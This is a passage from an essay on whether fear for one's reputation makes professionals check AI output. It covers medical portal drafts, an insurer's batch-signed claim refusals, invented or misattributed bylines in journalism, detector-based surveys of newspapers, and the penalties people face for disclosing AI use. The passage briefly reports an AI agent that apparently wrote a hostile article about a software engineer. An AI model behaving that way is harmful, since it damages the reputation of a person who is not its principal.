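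Evidence from real clinics is more encouraging than the experiment. The 75 health professionals in the New York study used only 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that clinicians used few drafts and needed to edit nearly all of those they used. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds a message, which implies that a reply still took more than four minutes, far longer than it would if clinicians were signing drafts unread.

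Doctors seem to protect patients mainly by distrusting mediocre AI drafts. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which analysed 146,000 portal conversations, found that correcting the AI's mistakes can use up time it was supposed to save. That protection will probably weaken as the drafts improve.

### A licence used as a formality

At the American health insurer Cigna, company doctors spent far less time than this on each decision they signed. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that a computer system flagged claims for tests and treatments that the company didn't consider acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. Doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

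At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each patient's file would take 25,000 hours, the work of about 75 full-time doctors over the same two months. The company didn't need doctors' judgement to find mismatched codes, but many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. The company met this requirement by having licensed doctors sign the refusals, even though they didn't review the claims.

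The checking condition explains why the doctors' reputations didn't prevent this. Patients saw a letter from an insurer and had little reason to learn which doctor had signed it. Company documents suggested that only about 5% of them would appeal. A doctor who slowed down to read the files would have fallen behind colleagues, so the incentives within the company favoured speed. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system was simple sorting software, not AI, and helped it pay doctors faster for routine, low-cost procedures.

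Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023, and in 2025 a judge dismissed some of their claims but let others proceed. A California law in force since January 2025 bars insurers from letting AI alone refuse care as medically unnecessary, and requires a licensed professional to make that decision. The law sets no minimum time for the review, so an insurer could still comply on paper with a signature that takes a second.

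## Checking that the named author did the work: bylines in journalism

Real doctors signed Cigna's refusals, but in several recent cases in journalism the named author of an article did not exist or had never seen it. Reputation restrains the person who does the work only if errors can be traced to that person, so somebody has to know which person or system produced or approved each part of the article.

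### What a byline certifies

Newspapers were slow to name their reporters. *Constrained authors*, a study of The New York Times and The Times of London, found that bylines spread gradually over the whole 20th century. Newspapers went from vouching for the news itself to vouching for the people who gathered and wrote it.

Bylines have never fully shown who did what. The editor of a small North Carolina paper told Poynter (2003), a journalism institute, that his policy was "you either wrote it or you didn't". Larger newsrooms split up the work. In 2001 a stringer, a local freelancer who files reports to a distant paper, sent The New York Times 1,000 words from Algiers during deadly riots. The Times did not name the stringer, according to The Village Voice's *Much Ado About Bylines*. Stone, who traced how the Times's bylines grew longer, describes a later rule that they should reflect substantial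 work by freelancers, stringers and clerks.

Editors assign stories, write headlines and decide what to fix, but articles usually don't name them. Press Watch, a media-criticism site, notes that Reuters is almost alone in naming the writers, reporters and editors of each article. Syndicated stories reveal even less about who did the work. AJR, a journalism magazine, describes a policy at the Dallas Morning News that credited outside copy only to "Wire Reports" and encouraged editors to combine several sources into one story.

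A byline meant that the named person had done a substantial part of the reporting or writing. Readers could not tell from it who had checked the quotations, or whether the paper had bought the article from elsewhere. This mattered less when every published story had a human reporter, even an uncredited one.

### Articles with no real author

In November 2022 the finance desk of CNET, a technology news site, began publishing explainers that an in-house AI tool had drafted. They ran under the byline "CNET Money Staff". Another news site, Futurism, revealed the practice in January 2023 and then found mistakes, as Thorbecke reports in *Plagued with errors*. According to B&T, one article implied that $10,000 in a savings account at 3% would earn $10,300 in a year, when it would earn $300.

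CNET had promised that an editor reviewed and fact-checked every article. Its own audit then led to corrections in 41 of the 77 AI-written articles, and Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* reports that CNET also edited some of them for plagiarism. The site paused the AI tool and shortened the byline to "CNET Money", with a clearer notice about AI. Any finance editor could have checked the interest calculation in a minute, but readers could not tell which editor had approved it.

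Sports Illustrated published product reviews under bylines with portraits and biographies. In November 2023 Futurism found one reviewer's portrait on a site that sells AI-generated headshots. The magazine's publisher, Arena Group, blamed a contractor, AdVon Commerce, which said humans had written the reviews under pen names. Futurism's sources said AI had written at least some of the reviews. Arena removed the articles and ended the contract.

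The publisher of *Sports Illustrated* dismissed its chief executive in December, the fourth executive to leave (Morris, 2023, *Sports Illustrated publisher fires its CEO*). The Week reports that the company gave only efficiency and revenue as its reasons, so nobody outside it can say how much the invented authors contributed to the decision.

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer printed a summer reading list that included books that do not exist. A freelancer had made it with an AI agent for King Features, a Hearst-owned syndicate that sold it to a handful of papers. The Sun-Times admitted that its editors had not reviewed the supplement and that nothing in it showed who had supplied it. Readers who trusted the list because of the paper's reputation were relying on a review that had not happened. King Features dropped the freelancer, and the Sun-Times promised to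 hold syndicated material to its own standards and label it.

### An invented freelancer with a real record

The best-documented invented author is "Margaux Blanchard", a supposed freelance journalist. Tobitt (2025) reports in *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles* that at least six publications had run stories under this name. Most of the stories quoted people nobody could trace.

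In May 2025, Wired published a story about couples who marry inside online games. Its editors became suspicious when the writer could not supply the details its payment system required and asked for PayPal or a check instead. Two AI detectors classified the text as human-written, but a closer look at the people in the story showed that it was fabricated. According to Tobitt, in *Wired says 'AI-written' story did not have 'proper fact-check process'*, Wired admitted that it had skipped the proper fact-check and the senior edit that first-time contributors should generally get.

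Wired took the story down after two weeks, with a note saying only that it did not meet editorial standards, so the writer's name was not discredited. Business Insider left two "Blanchard" essays online until August, then removed them within two and a half hours of an inquiry from Press Gazette, a British trade publication. Business Insider eventually deleted 38 essays over doubts about their authors. Press Gazette had learned of the writer from the editor of Dispatch, a small magazine, who had received a pitch about a Colorado mining town called Gravemont and could find no trace of it.

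Another editor who had turned "Blanchard" down said he might have accepted the pitch if he had first seen the bylines in well-known publications. Earlier bylines did help "Daniel Robson", an apparently AI-generated writer whose work Canadian news outlets published more than two dozen times. The editor of one, Policy Options, had accepted an article partly because others had run his work, and called this "a form of trust cascade". An AI-written article takes almost no time or money to produce, so the person behind an invented name can easily build up a record and loses little by abandoning the name when caught.

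Paying writers turned out to be a better check on their identity than editing their articles. The Mississippi Free Press discovered a fake columnist in April 2026 because the name on the invoice did not match the byline. The Ottawa Citizen did not pay "Robson" for his opinion pieces, so it could not catch him this way.

### Quotations that real people can deny

The technology site Ars Technica published a story on February 13, 2026 about an AI agent that had apparently written a hostile article about a software engineer. The engineer pointed out that the story quoted him saying things he had never said. Two days later the site retracted the story, and Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) called the fabricated quotations "a serious failure of our standards".

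The reporter responsible said he had been working with a fever. An experimental tool had refused to extract quotations from the engineer's blog post, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with a paraphrase, which he mistook for the original words and did not check against the post. He said the co-author who shared his byline had no part in the error. By the end of the month he had lost his job, as Harrison Dupré reports in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*.

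Reputation worked here about as well as it can in journalism. A real person had signed the story, and the false quotations were attributed to a man who had good reason to read it and object. He provided the check that an opposing lawyer provides in court. The risk to the reporter's reputation still did not prevent the error, even though the reporter covered AI and knew that chatbots invent things. Ars has since banned the use of AI to extract or summarise anything it attributes to a named source.

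People who are misquoted do not always notice, or do not complain quickly. The New York Times took more than two weeks to correct a remark it had attributed to Canada's opposition leader, which was actually an AI's summary of his views. In March 2026 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that 15 of 53 blog posts by a former chief executive of the publisher Mediahuis Ireland contained quotations its journalist could not verify. The blogger had noticed the problem in two of the posts months earlier and left them uncorrected. Mediahuis suspended him from a fellowship. One person he misquoted wrote in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) that there is little accountability in blaming a chatbot.

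| Outlet | Who noticed | Time before removal or correction | What the author lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNET | Futurism | up to about two months | nothing known (no author named) |
| Business Insider | Press Gazette | four months | an invented name |
| Wired | its own staff, over a payment | two weeks | an invented name |
| Ars Technica | the misquoted engineer | two days | his job |
| The New York Times (book review) | a reader | about two months | further work for the paper |
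| Science | the journalist whose name the author used | three months | perhaps a £1,000 fee |

*Most details come from the running list of cases kept by Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*.*

A reader caught the faulty book review because it resembled one in The Guardian. The freelance reviewer admitted that an AI tool had inserted the Guardian's material into his draft. In most of the other cases, readers depended on someone with a professional or personal reason to check.

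### Real names on other people's work

In the Science case, someone impersonating an established British science writer sold the magazine a story about how heartbeats affect the brain, dealing with editors and sources only by email. Science removed the piece in September 2026 after seeing the real writer's warnings online, and found that two quotations had come from other people's published stories. The real writer feared that an editor whom the impostor had let down would refuse her next pitch. A false byline can therefore damage the reputation of someone who had no part in the work.

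Publishers have misused their own reporters' names too. In September 2026 Cleveland.com ran a story under the name of a government reporter who was on her honeymoon. She had not written or reviewed it, and she publicly asked whether the site thought it owned her name. The site said someone had added her byline by mistake, and it reassigned the story to its "Express Desk", which produces articles with AI help. Deck (2026) notes in *Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?* that in November the local news site Billy Penn found that the author pages of at least three centraljersey.com journalists listed stories they had not written.

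A genuine byline can also imply more care than one person could give. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, describes a business news site where a single name appeared on more than 50 stories a day. Someone who worked ten hours without a break would have less than 12 minutes for each, including any checking. Readers can trace an error to the named reporter, but the reporter cannot plausibly have verified much.

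### Opinion pages and the question of whose words they are

Newspapers disagree about what a byline on an opinion article means. In June 2026 the Sydney Morning Herald removed a piece that an academic had drafted with AI from 40,000 words of her own material. In August the Financial Times kept a Harvard professor's column online but added a note that he had broken its rules by using AI to condense a draft. Less than two weeks later The Wall Street Journal defended a hedge-fund billionaire who had used AI to write an article on government bond buybacks without disclosing it. He replied, "My name is on the piece. It's my message."

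The Journal's opinion editor asked whether the article reflected the author's original argument and whether the author had the standing to make it. This is a sensible test for opinion articles, because their readers mostly want to know what the author thinks, and a prominent investor loses standing if the argument is foolish, whoever chose the words. The test does not show whether anyone checked the facts, and it is no use for news, where readers need to know that someone spoke to the people quoted.

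Many readers objected to Druckenmiller's op-ed anyway. In *The Druckenmiller op-ed proves AI detection was never the point*, Pachal (2026) argues that readers judge AI writing on sight, before anyone runs a detector. He admits to deleting dashes from his own sentences because he fears sounding like a chatbot. His worry suggests that writers can now hurt their reputations through style as well as errors.

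### How much of the newspaper AI writes

The cases above are the ones that somebody noticed. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, tried to measure the rest. They used Pangram, a commercial AI detector, to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. It labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and 4.0% as a mixture of human and AI writing, or 9.1% in total after rounding.

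The researchers then manually checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper. Only seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had not published a policy on it.

Pangram estimates its false alarm rate on news at about one in 100,000, and an independent test found 0.08%. Russell and colleagues also tested Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when almost nobody could have used a chatbot, and it flagged five, or 0.1%. At that rate it would wrongly flag about 190 of the 186,507 articles, against the 17,059 it did flag. A second detector, GPTZero, also flagged 78.4% of a sample that Pangram had called AI-generated. If the same held for every flagged article, the share of AI-generated articles would be nearer 7%. Pangram's staff helped to write the study, so the outside checks matter. The total is solid enough to show that AI writing was common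 in newspapers and that readers seldom knew.

Neither detector can show whether a person checked the text. A manual review of 100 articles that Pangram labelled AI-generated and 100 it labelled human provides better evidence. The researchers found at least one fabricated or false claim in 41% of the articles labelled AI-generated and 5% of those labelled human. Some of the gap may reflect differences between newspapers, because small papers use AI the most and probably also have the fewest editors.

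Taken at face value, the difference of 36 points implies about 3,500 extra faulty articles, give or take a thousand, among the roughly 9,800 that Pangram called fully AI-generated. Tobitt's list of the main AI failures in journalism has just over 30 entries, from several countries over almost four years. It leaves out minor corrections, and some entries cover dozens of articles. Still, the share of errors that anyone publicly traces to a newspaper writer may well be below 1%.

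Suppose 36% of unchecked AI articles contain an error, and each error has a 1% chance of being exposed. A reporter with $20,000 to lose would then expect to lose $72 by publishing one unchecked article (0.36 × 0.01 × $20,000). That would pay for more than two hours of checking at $30 an hour, so the reporter has good reason to check even when exposure is rare. A contributor with only $1,000 at stake would expect to lose $3.60, which would pay for about seven minutes of checking, and nobody has anything personal at stake in an article signed "staff".

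The pattern of AI use fits this reasoning. Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles for AI use at papers with a circulation above 100,000, compared with 9.3% at smaller ones. Larger papers have more reputation to protect, but they also have more staff, so this comparison proves little. Comparing writers within The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal is more informative. In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged 4.6% of these papers' opinion articles and 0.7% of their other articles. Most of the opinion writers it flagged were occasional guests, including politicians and executives, who earn their living elsewhere. The rate among veteran columnists was below 0.5%. Guests may also know less about a paper's rules, but columnists have more to lose in journalism than guests do.

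### When the accusation may be wrong

Outsiders now use detectors to expose undisclosed AI writing. In *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram*, Ruberry (2026) credits Pangram with helping to reveal AI use at The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. Detectors make exposure more likely, but they sometimes implicate people who did nothing wrong.

A flag from the detector is more likely to be wrong where AI writing is rarer. In 2025, it flagged about 3.4% of opinion articles in the national papers. If it flags 0.1% of honest articles, roughly one in 34 of those flags falls on an innocent writer. It flagged only 0.7% of news articles in the same papers, so the figure there would be about one in seven.

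A dispute from late November 2026 shows how hard it is to settle a charge that a writer used AI. The New York Times published an essay by a psychotherapist, and readers posted Pangram results that classified more than 70% of it as AI-written. He denied using AI for this or any other article (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*). Pangram gave even higher scores to several of his other recent pieces but classified his older ones, including a Times essay from 2012, as human-written. He said his style had changed over two decades.

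Several false flags on one writer would be very unlikely if the errors were independent. But they would not be independent if his natural style resembled a chatbot's, so the results don't prove that he used one. He asked whether writers must now document how they work in case they have to defend themselves. Keeping drafts and notes is probably worth the trouble for a freelancer whose income depends on their reputation.

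### Publishers with no reputation to lose

Some sites have no loyal readers to lose. In June 2026 the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) complained in an article republished by Techdirt about a site called News-USA Today, which is unrelated to USA Today. In two months the site had published quotes from five made-up EFF experts. EFF wrote to the site's listed contacts and got no answer. The site then quoted EFF's executive director under an invented name.

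Such a publisher does not meet the condition for checking, however high its error rate, because L is close to zero. Its visitors probably come from a search engine, pay nothing and may never return, so it has no repeat business to lose. Its errors harm the people and groups it misquotes instead.

A search engine can still penalize a publisher when its readers cannot. Brown Brothers Media bought sites such as Space Daily and VegOut, laid off dozens of writers, and then published large numbers of AI-generated articles under invented names. It admitted that some of the contributors' credentials were not real and switched to "editorial team" bylines, but Futurism still found personal essays under them. According to Tobitt, Google seemed to have begun suppressing the sites before Futurism exposed them in September 2026, and the company reportedly stopped publishing afterwards. Because the lost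 traffic and the bad publicity both came before that, their effects cannot be separated.

Other operators have no reputation of their own and rely on someone else's. OpenAI found that users in Iran had placed almost 100 articles with around a dozen outlets under seven false names. One article reached a small Florida paper through a think tank that often supplied the paper with columns, so the publisher did not check who the author was.

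### Byline strikes and disclosure bills

Journalists can withhold their bylines to avoid vouching for something they did not make. In October 2026 unionised journalists at two Ohio papers, the Akron Beacon Journal and the Kent Ravenna Record-Courier, did so for 14 days. They wanted their employer, USA TODAY Co., to remove their names from stories that carried a new AI chatbot, according to Editor and Publisher's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines for 14 days*. A reader who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot beside a reporter's story may well blame the reporter.

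Bylines also affect reporters' careers, as an earlier dispute that did not involve AI showed. In February 2025, editors at The Wall Street Journal planned to allow no more than three names on a story. The union, IAPE, objected in *Denying Credit Where it's Due* that managers themselves cite bylines in performance reviews and disciplinary meetings. If the employer uses bylines to judge its reporters, a false one distorts the record on which a reporter's next job or pay rise depends. Accurate credit also helps readers, who need the same record to know whom to hold responsible.

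The NY FAIR News Act, a New York State bill introduced in February 2026, proposed requiring outlets to label news that generative AI had substantially written and to have a person review it before publication. The European Union's AI Act also requires labels on AI-generated text on matters of public interest, but exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility.

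With a label, readers would know which stories a machine had drafted, information that most of the 200 flagged articles did not include. They still would not know who had checked the facts, and enforcement would depend on internal records or on detectors that sometimes mistake a person's work for a machine's. Labels can also reduce readers' trust in an outlet, which gives a careless publisher a reason to leave them off.

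### What readers can punish

Readers can stop reading an outlet, but they can avoid a particular writer only if the byline is accurate. In most of these cases it was missing, invented or attached to the wrong person, so angry readers blame the outlet. Their anger is a weak safeguard where people arrive by chance, and works best where they subscribe or come back every day, as at Ars Technica, whose readers filled a long comment thread with complaints.

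Outlets also decide how much to tell their readers. Wired did not explain why it had removed the wedding story until Press Gazette reported on it three months later. When an outlet writes only that an article "did not meet our standards", readers can't tell whether an interview was invented or the lapse was minor, and other editors aren't warned about the impostor. Wired's later explanation was more useful because it included the steps its editors had skipped.

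A search for a story's author will often show whether that person appears anywhere outside the outlet, though impostors now copy real authors. Looking up the people and places in the story is a stronger test, and it is how the Dispatch editor caught "Blanchard". When a story quotes identifiable people, several of them have a reason to expose an error. Without traceable sources, readers must rely almost entirely on the outlet's own checking, which they cannot see.

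## Checking whether fear for one's reputation leads people to hide AI use

Professionals who sign their work can lose standing for using AI, even when the work is sound. This disclosure penalty gives them a reason to hide their AI use. Fear for their reputation is supposed to make them check AI output, but it may also lead them to hide that output from people who could check it for them.

### What people lose by admitting it

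*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. More than 5,000 people took part (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Students' trust in a professor fell 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers who used AI fell 20%. Trust still fell when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the text, or that a human had reviewed its output.

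A follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), looked for the reason. The researchers asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter dismissing a colleague. Those who saw that ChatGPT had drafted it rated their trust in the managing director at 2.38 on average, compared with 2.81 for the rest. These participants also rated the director as less committed and less sincere, and the director's way of working as less typical. Using a chatbot to write a dismissal letter looks bad, so the result may not carry over to tasks such as preparing a tax return.

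Colleagues judge AI users too. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with more than 4,400 people (described in Dolan, 2025, *People who use AI may pay a social price*). In one, 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, from another source or from nobody, and rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent. In another, 1,718 people chose between job candidates and earned more if their choice performed well. Those who did not use AI tended to pick candidates who didn't either, while frequent users preferred candidates who used it daily. All of these participants were judging strangers, and Reif thinks the effect could be weaker for someone with an established reputation.

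Doctors were harsher in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins to rate a fictional doctor treating a patient with diabetes. On a seven-point scale, they rated the doctor's clinical skill at 5.93 when the doctor used no AI, 4.99 when the doctor used AI only to verify a decision already made, and 3.79 when AI was the main tool for the decision. The same clinicians rated AI as useful for making accurate assessments. They were volunteers from a mailing list of about 4,000 and answered in August and September 2024, so the size of the penalty today is uncertain.

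Patients seem to judge AI use less harshly. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for family doctors. Doctors whose advertisement mentioned AI scored lower on competence, trustworthiness and empathy, even if they used it only for administration. Willingness to book an appointment with them was also lower, at 3.15 to 3.32 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.61 when the advertisement didn't mention AI.

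### Whether the penalty fades as AI becomes normal

The best evidence comes from two experiments on software engineers who review each other's code. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) found that reviewers rated an engineer 9% less competent for identical code if they believed the engineer had used AI. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. It came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI, and at the company studied 41% had.

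Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, repeated the test at Microsoft with 447 engineers, 97.8% of whom used AI to write code. Each reviewed four pieces of code whose descriptions said whether the author had used AI and whether the author was junior or senior. The AI label made no detectable difference to ratings of the code or its author, and the study was large enough to have found a penalty as big as the earlier one. Reviewers did give junior authors lower ratings for the same code, so they noticed at least some of the information about the author. The researchers did not ask whether reviewers had noticed the AI label, so some may have missed it.

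The penalty for using AI has not faded in creative writing. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) found that people rate a piece of writing lower if they believe an AI wrote it or helped write it. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary of this research, reports an average drop of 6.2% across 16 experiments with 27,491 people, and says the drop held steady while AI changed rapidly.

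The table compares these results using d, the gap between two groups' average ratings divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small and a d of 0.8 large.

| Study | Who judged whom | Penalty (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, AI as main tool | clinicians judging a doctor's skill | 1.5 |
| Yang and colleagues, AI to verify | clinicians judging a doctor's skill | 0.6 |
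| Schilke and Reimann, dismissal letter | members of the public judging a manager | 0.46 |
| Acar and colleagues, all reviewers | engineers judging an engineer | 0.31 |
| *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* | members of the public judging creative writing | 0.24 |
| Reis and colleagues | members of the public judging a doctor's competence | 0.16 to 0.30 |
| Butler and colleagues | engineers judging an engineer | 0.07, not distinguishable from zero |

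*The values for Yang and colleagues are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.*

The penalty seems to depend mostly on whether the judge uses AI for the same kind of work. Reif and colleagues found that it disappeared for digital tasks that clearly suit AI, such as sending personalised emails. Schilke and Reimann found that it shrank but did not vanish among people with favourable views of technology. A lawyer whose colleagues all use AI may therefore have little to fear from them but still have reason to worry about a client who has never tried it.

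### How readers respond to labels on news

UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two experiments on whether people believe news written by generative AI, and concludes that disclosing AI use reduces trust. Other researchers found that people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated less accurate, even when the headlines were true and written by humans, because readers assumed that nobody had supervised the AI.

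The effect of disclosing AI use may depend on how detailed the disclosure is. Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, showed 40 people news articles with no AI label, a one-line label or a detailed one. Trust and subscriptions fell only with the detailed label, but readers checked the sources more often with either. A short label might get readers to check sources without losing the outlet much trust or many subscriptions, though 40 people are too few to rule out a modest loss of trust. When readers check more, they are also more likely to find errors, which gives the outlet a reason to check the article first.

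### From the penalty to hiding

Reif and colleagues asked 497 people to imagine using either AI or an ordinary software tool at work. Those who imagined using AI expected harsher judgments and said they would be less likely to tell anyone. In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (2026), Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins gave 547 people an email or a social media post and told them whether a human, an AI or both had written it. The readers thought it was important to disclose AI use, but they trusted the text less when its author had used AI.

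Freelancers have a particular reason to hide AI use. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) points out that public reviews and platform scores largely decide whether they get more work, so disappointing one client can lose them others. *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of Students' AI Use Concealment Intention* (2026) links students' intention to hide AI use with stigma and unclear rules, and finds it weaker where students feel fairly treated and supported.

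Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls most when someone else reveals the AI use, so hiding it is risky. Suppose that telling a client about AI costs a lawyer $3,000 in future work and that being found out costs $5,000. Hiding then costs less on average unless the chance of being found out exceeds 60% ($3,000 / $5,000). If the client would learn of it only through an exposed error, and half of errors are exposed, a lawyer whose tool errs in one brief in twenty would be found out about once in forty unchecked briefs. Over forty briefs, the chance of being found out is about 64%, so a lawyer who thinks that far ahead would do slightly better to disclose at the start. With a tool that errs in one brief in a hundred, the chance is only about 18%, so better tools make hiding safer.

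When some people hide their AI use, they also harm people who did not use AI, because others doubt honest denials. In Niszczota and Grützner's (2026) *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, 491 people in Britain could spend their own money to destroy the bonus of someone who had counted emojis in pictures, with or without an AI's help. They spent about 7 pence each to destroy, on average, 36% of the bonus of people who had used the AI for every picture. People who merely said they had not used it lost more than people whom the system had recorded as not using it.

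*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) draws on an economic argument about markets where buyers cannot see quality. If users who disclose AI use are penalized and those who hide it are not, more users stop disclosing, until readers can infer nothing from the absence of a statement. The paper concludes that voluntary disclosure will not become a workable standard. The practice of the American newspapers, which seldom told readers about AI-written articles, fits this conclusion.

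### Why hidden use gets less checking

A supervisor who knows that a chatbot produced a draft can start by looking up its citations, but one who thinks a trusted colleague wrote it will probably read for argument and style. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, two of the three sanctioned lawyers did not know that anyone had used AI, and neither looked up the added citations. Nothing suggests that the partner who used ChatGPT meant to deceive them, but their ignorance had the same effect as deception.

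When people use AI on a private account, the firm also has no record of it. When an error comes to light, nobody can tell which other documents came from the same tool. The outside firm in *Johnson v. Dunn* had to go through hundreds of old filings. With a log, it might have needed to check only a few.

Workers often hide their AI use selectively. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) found that they conceal it from managers and evaluators but discuss it openly with peers. However, one worker who had AI do a whole database design now gets questions from colleagues who take them for an expert.

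People who hide AI use have an extra reason to check the output, since an invented citation would give them away. *The Fabricated Front* describes workers who test the output for fabrications before the client can find any. But the same motive leads people to remove whatever looks like AI, whether or not it is wrong. An early-years teacher deletes the dashes from AI-written observations of children, which makes the text less suspicious but doesn't make it more accurate. People hiding AI use also have little extra reason to look for errors that could pass as ordinary human mistakes, such as citing a real case for something it did not decide.

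Disclosing AI use doesn't guarantee that others will check the work more closely either. Readers in Prajod's study checked more when they saw a label, but the Microsoft reviewers left no more comments on code labelled as AI-assisted than on other code. Where everyone uses AI, reviewers may no longer learn anything from the label.

### When lawyers hid AI use from a judge

Several courts have found that a lawyer's first explanation concealed or misdescribed the use of AI. *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have* (Belanger, 2025) reviewed 23 cases in which courts sanctioned lawyers over AI errors. A Louisiana lawyer blamed false citations on an AI research tool from Westlaw. After the judge demanded the research history, it emerged that she had taken the citations from a suspended lawyer and only assumed that they came from Westlaw. The court fined her $1,000 for signing work without knowing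 who or what had produced it. An Iowa lawyer mentioned AI only after an appeals court ordered her to explain her mistakes.

In a New York case, the lawyer first admitted using Microsoft's Copilot, then claimed that hackers had inserted the errors, and after the court's lunch break admitted using Copilot again. The judge fined him $1,000, and referred him to a grievance committee because the episode raised doubts about his honesty. The lawyers in *Lnu* and *Fletcher*, who also admitted AI use only under questioning, received heavier penalties for their lack of candour.

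These lawyers were already in trouble over errors, so they may have feared the sanction more than any stigma attached to AI. The cases also leave out everyone who hid AI use and was never caught. They do show that a judge can find out the truth by asking for records, which a client or a patient usually can't do.

### People who stay away from AI

Some professionals respond to the same fear by not using AI. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) reports 16 interviews with practitioners and researchers in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. A participant from medicine cited "the reputational risk of being wrong". One from law said it had become "a little shameful" even to use ChatGPT for legal work, and another described lawyers' adoption of AI as "at your own peril". Only two of the 16 worked in law, but their caution is understandable after *Mata*.

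This caution prevents some errors, because a lawyer who never opens a chatbot cannot file its fabrications. It can also make work less accurate. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) reports an experiment in which 450 freelancers categorised images with AI recommendations, and those who did well could win a better-paid second job. When the evaluator could see how often they had switched to the AI's answer, they switched in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. This happened even though the workers knew that the evaluator was supposed to judge only expected accuracy.

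The workers' fear was justified. When Almog later had returning workers rate one another, taking the AI's advice three more times lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did. A worker who followed the AI three times and corrected one answer as a result would therefore not get a better rating.

HR Reporter's *Competence penalty* reports that, at the company Acar and colleagues studied, 43% of male engineers and 31% of female engineers were using the AI tool a year after its launch. The women said they had no objection to the tool and that it made them more productive. The researchers attribute much of the gap to fear of looking incompetent, which fits the larger penalty women faced for using AI.

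Whether avoiding AI is good depends on the tool and the task. It makes sense for a lawyer whose chatbot invents cases and who has no time to look them up, but it would have been a mistake for the pathologists who had the accurate lung-cancer tool.

### Making disclosure safe and errors costly

An institution can lower the lawyer's cost of admitting AI use, raise the cost of being caught hiding it, or both. If it cuts the cost of admitting from $3,000 to $500, hiding costs the lawyer more on average once the chance of being found out passes 10%, instead of 60%. If it leaves that cost alone and adds a $10,000 penalty for concealment, the threshold is 20% ($3,000 / $15,000). Lowering the cost of admitting is kinder to staff, but a firm can do little about what its clients think, so it will probably need some penalty too.

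Making AI use ordinary is the most promising way to reduce the harm that admitting it can do to a person's reputation. In the interview study *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), a data analyst had assumed that only junior staff like himself used AI and was surprised to learn that his boss did too. A senior partner who says openly which parts of a brief came from AI, and how they were checked, shows juniors that they can do the same.

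The institution also has to decide who sees the record. Almog's freelancers used AI less when the person deciding on their next contract could see whether they used it, and telling that person about their good track records did not change this. A firm could therefore send its AI log to whoever checks the work and keep it out of performance reviews, which would count only the errors that got through. The log is more useful if it records what the AI did. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* recommends disclosing AI use separately for each stage of the research, because an author can see a clumsy edit, while a mistake in statistical analysis stays hidden unless someone repeats the work.

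Many journals forbid peer reviewers to use AI, so a reviewer who has used it cannot disclose it without admitting to breaking the rules. Schilke and Reimann point out that when disclosure is required but not enforced, people who comply bear the penalty for disclosing while those who hide their AI use avoid it. Courts that demand sworn certificates about AI face the same problem.

A firm can avoid relying on lawyers to disclose AI use by looking up every citation, whoever wrote the draft. Suppose that AI drafted 500 of a firm's 1,000 briefs, that 5% of those contain an invented case, and that lawyers admit to using AI in only 200. Checking the 200 at $300 each costs $60,000 and catches 10 of the 25 faulty briefs. Checking the other 800 costs $240,000 and catches the remaining 15, at $16,000 each, which is worth paying only if a faulty brief does more than $16,000 of damage. The firm could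 catch the same errors for less if it persuaded more lawyers to disclose their AI use.

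## Judging how much an institution's name adds

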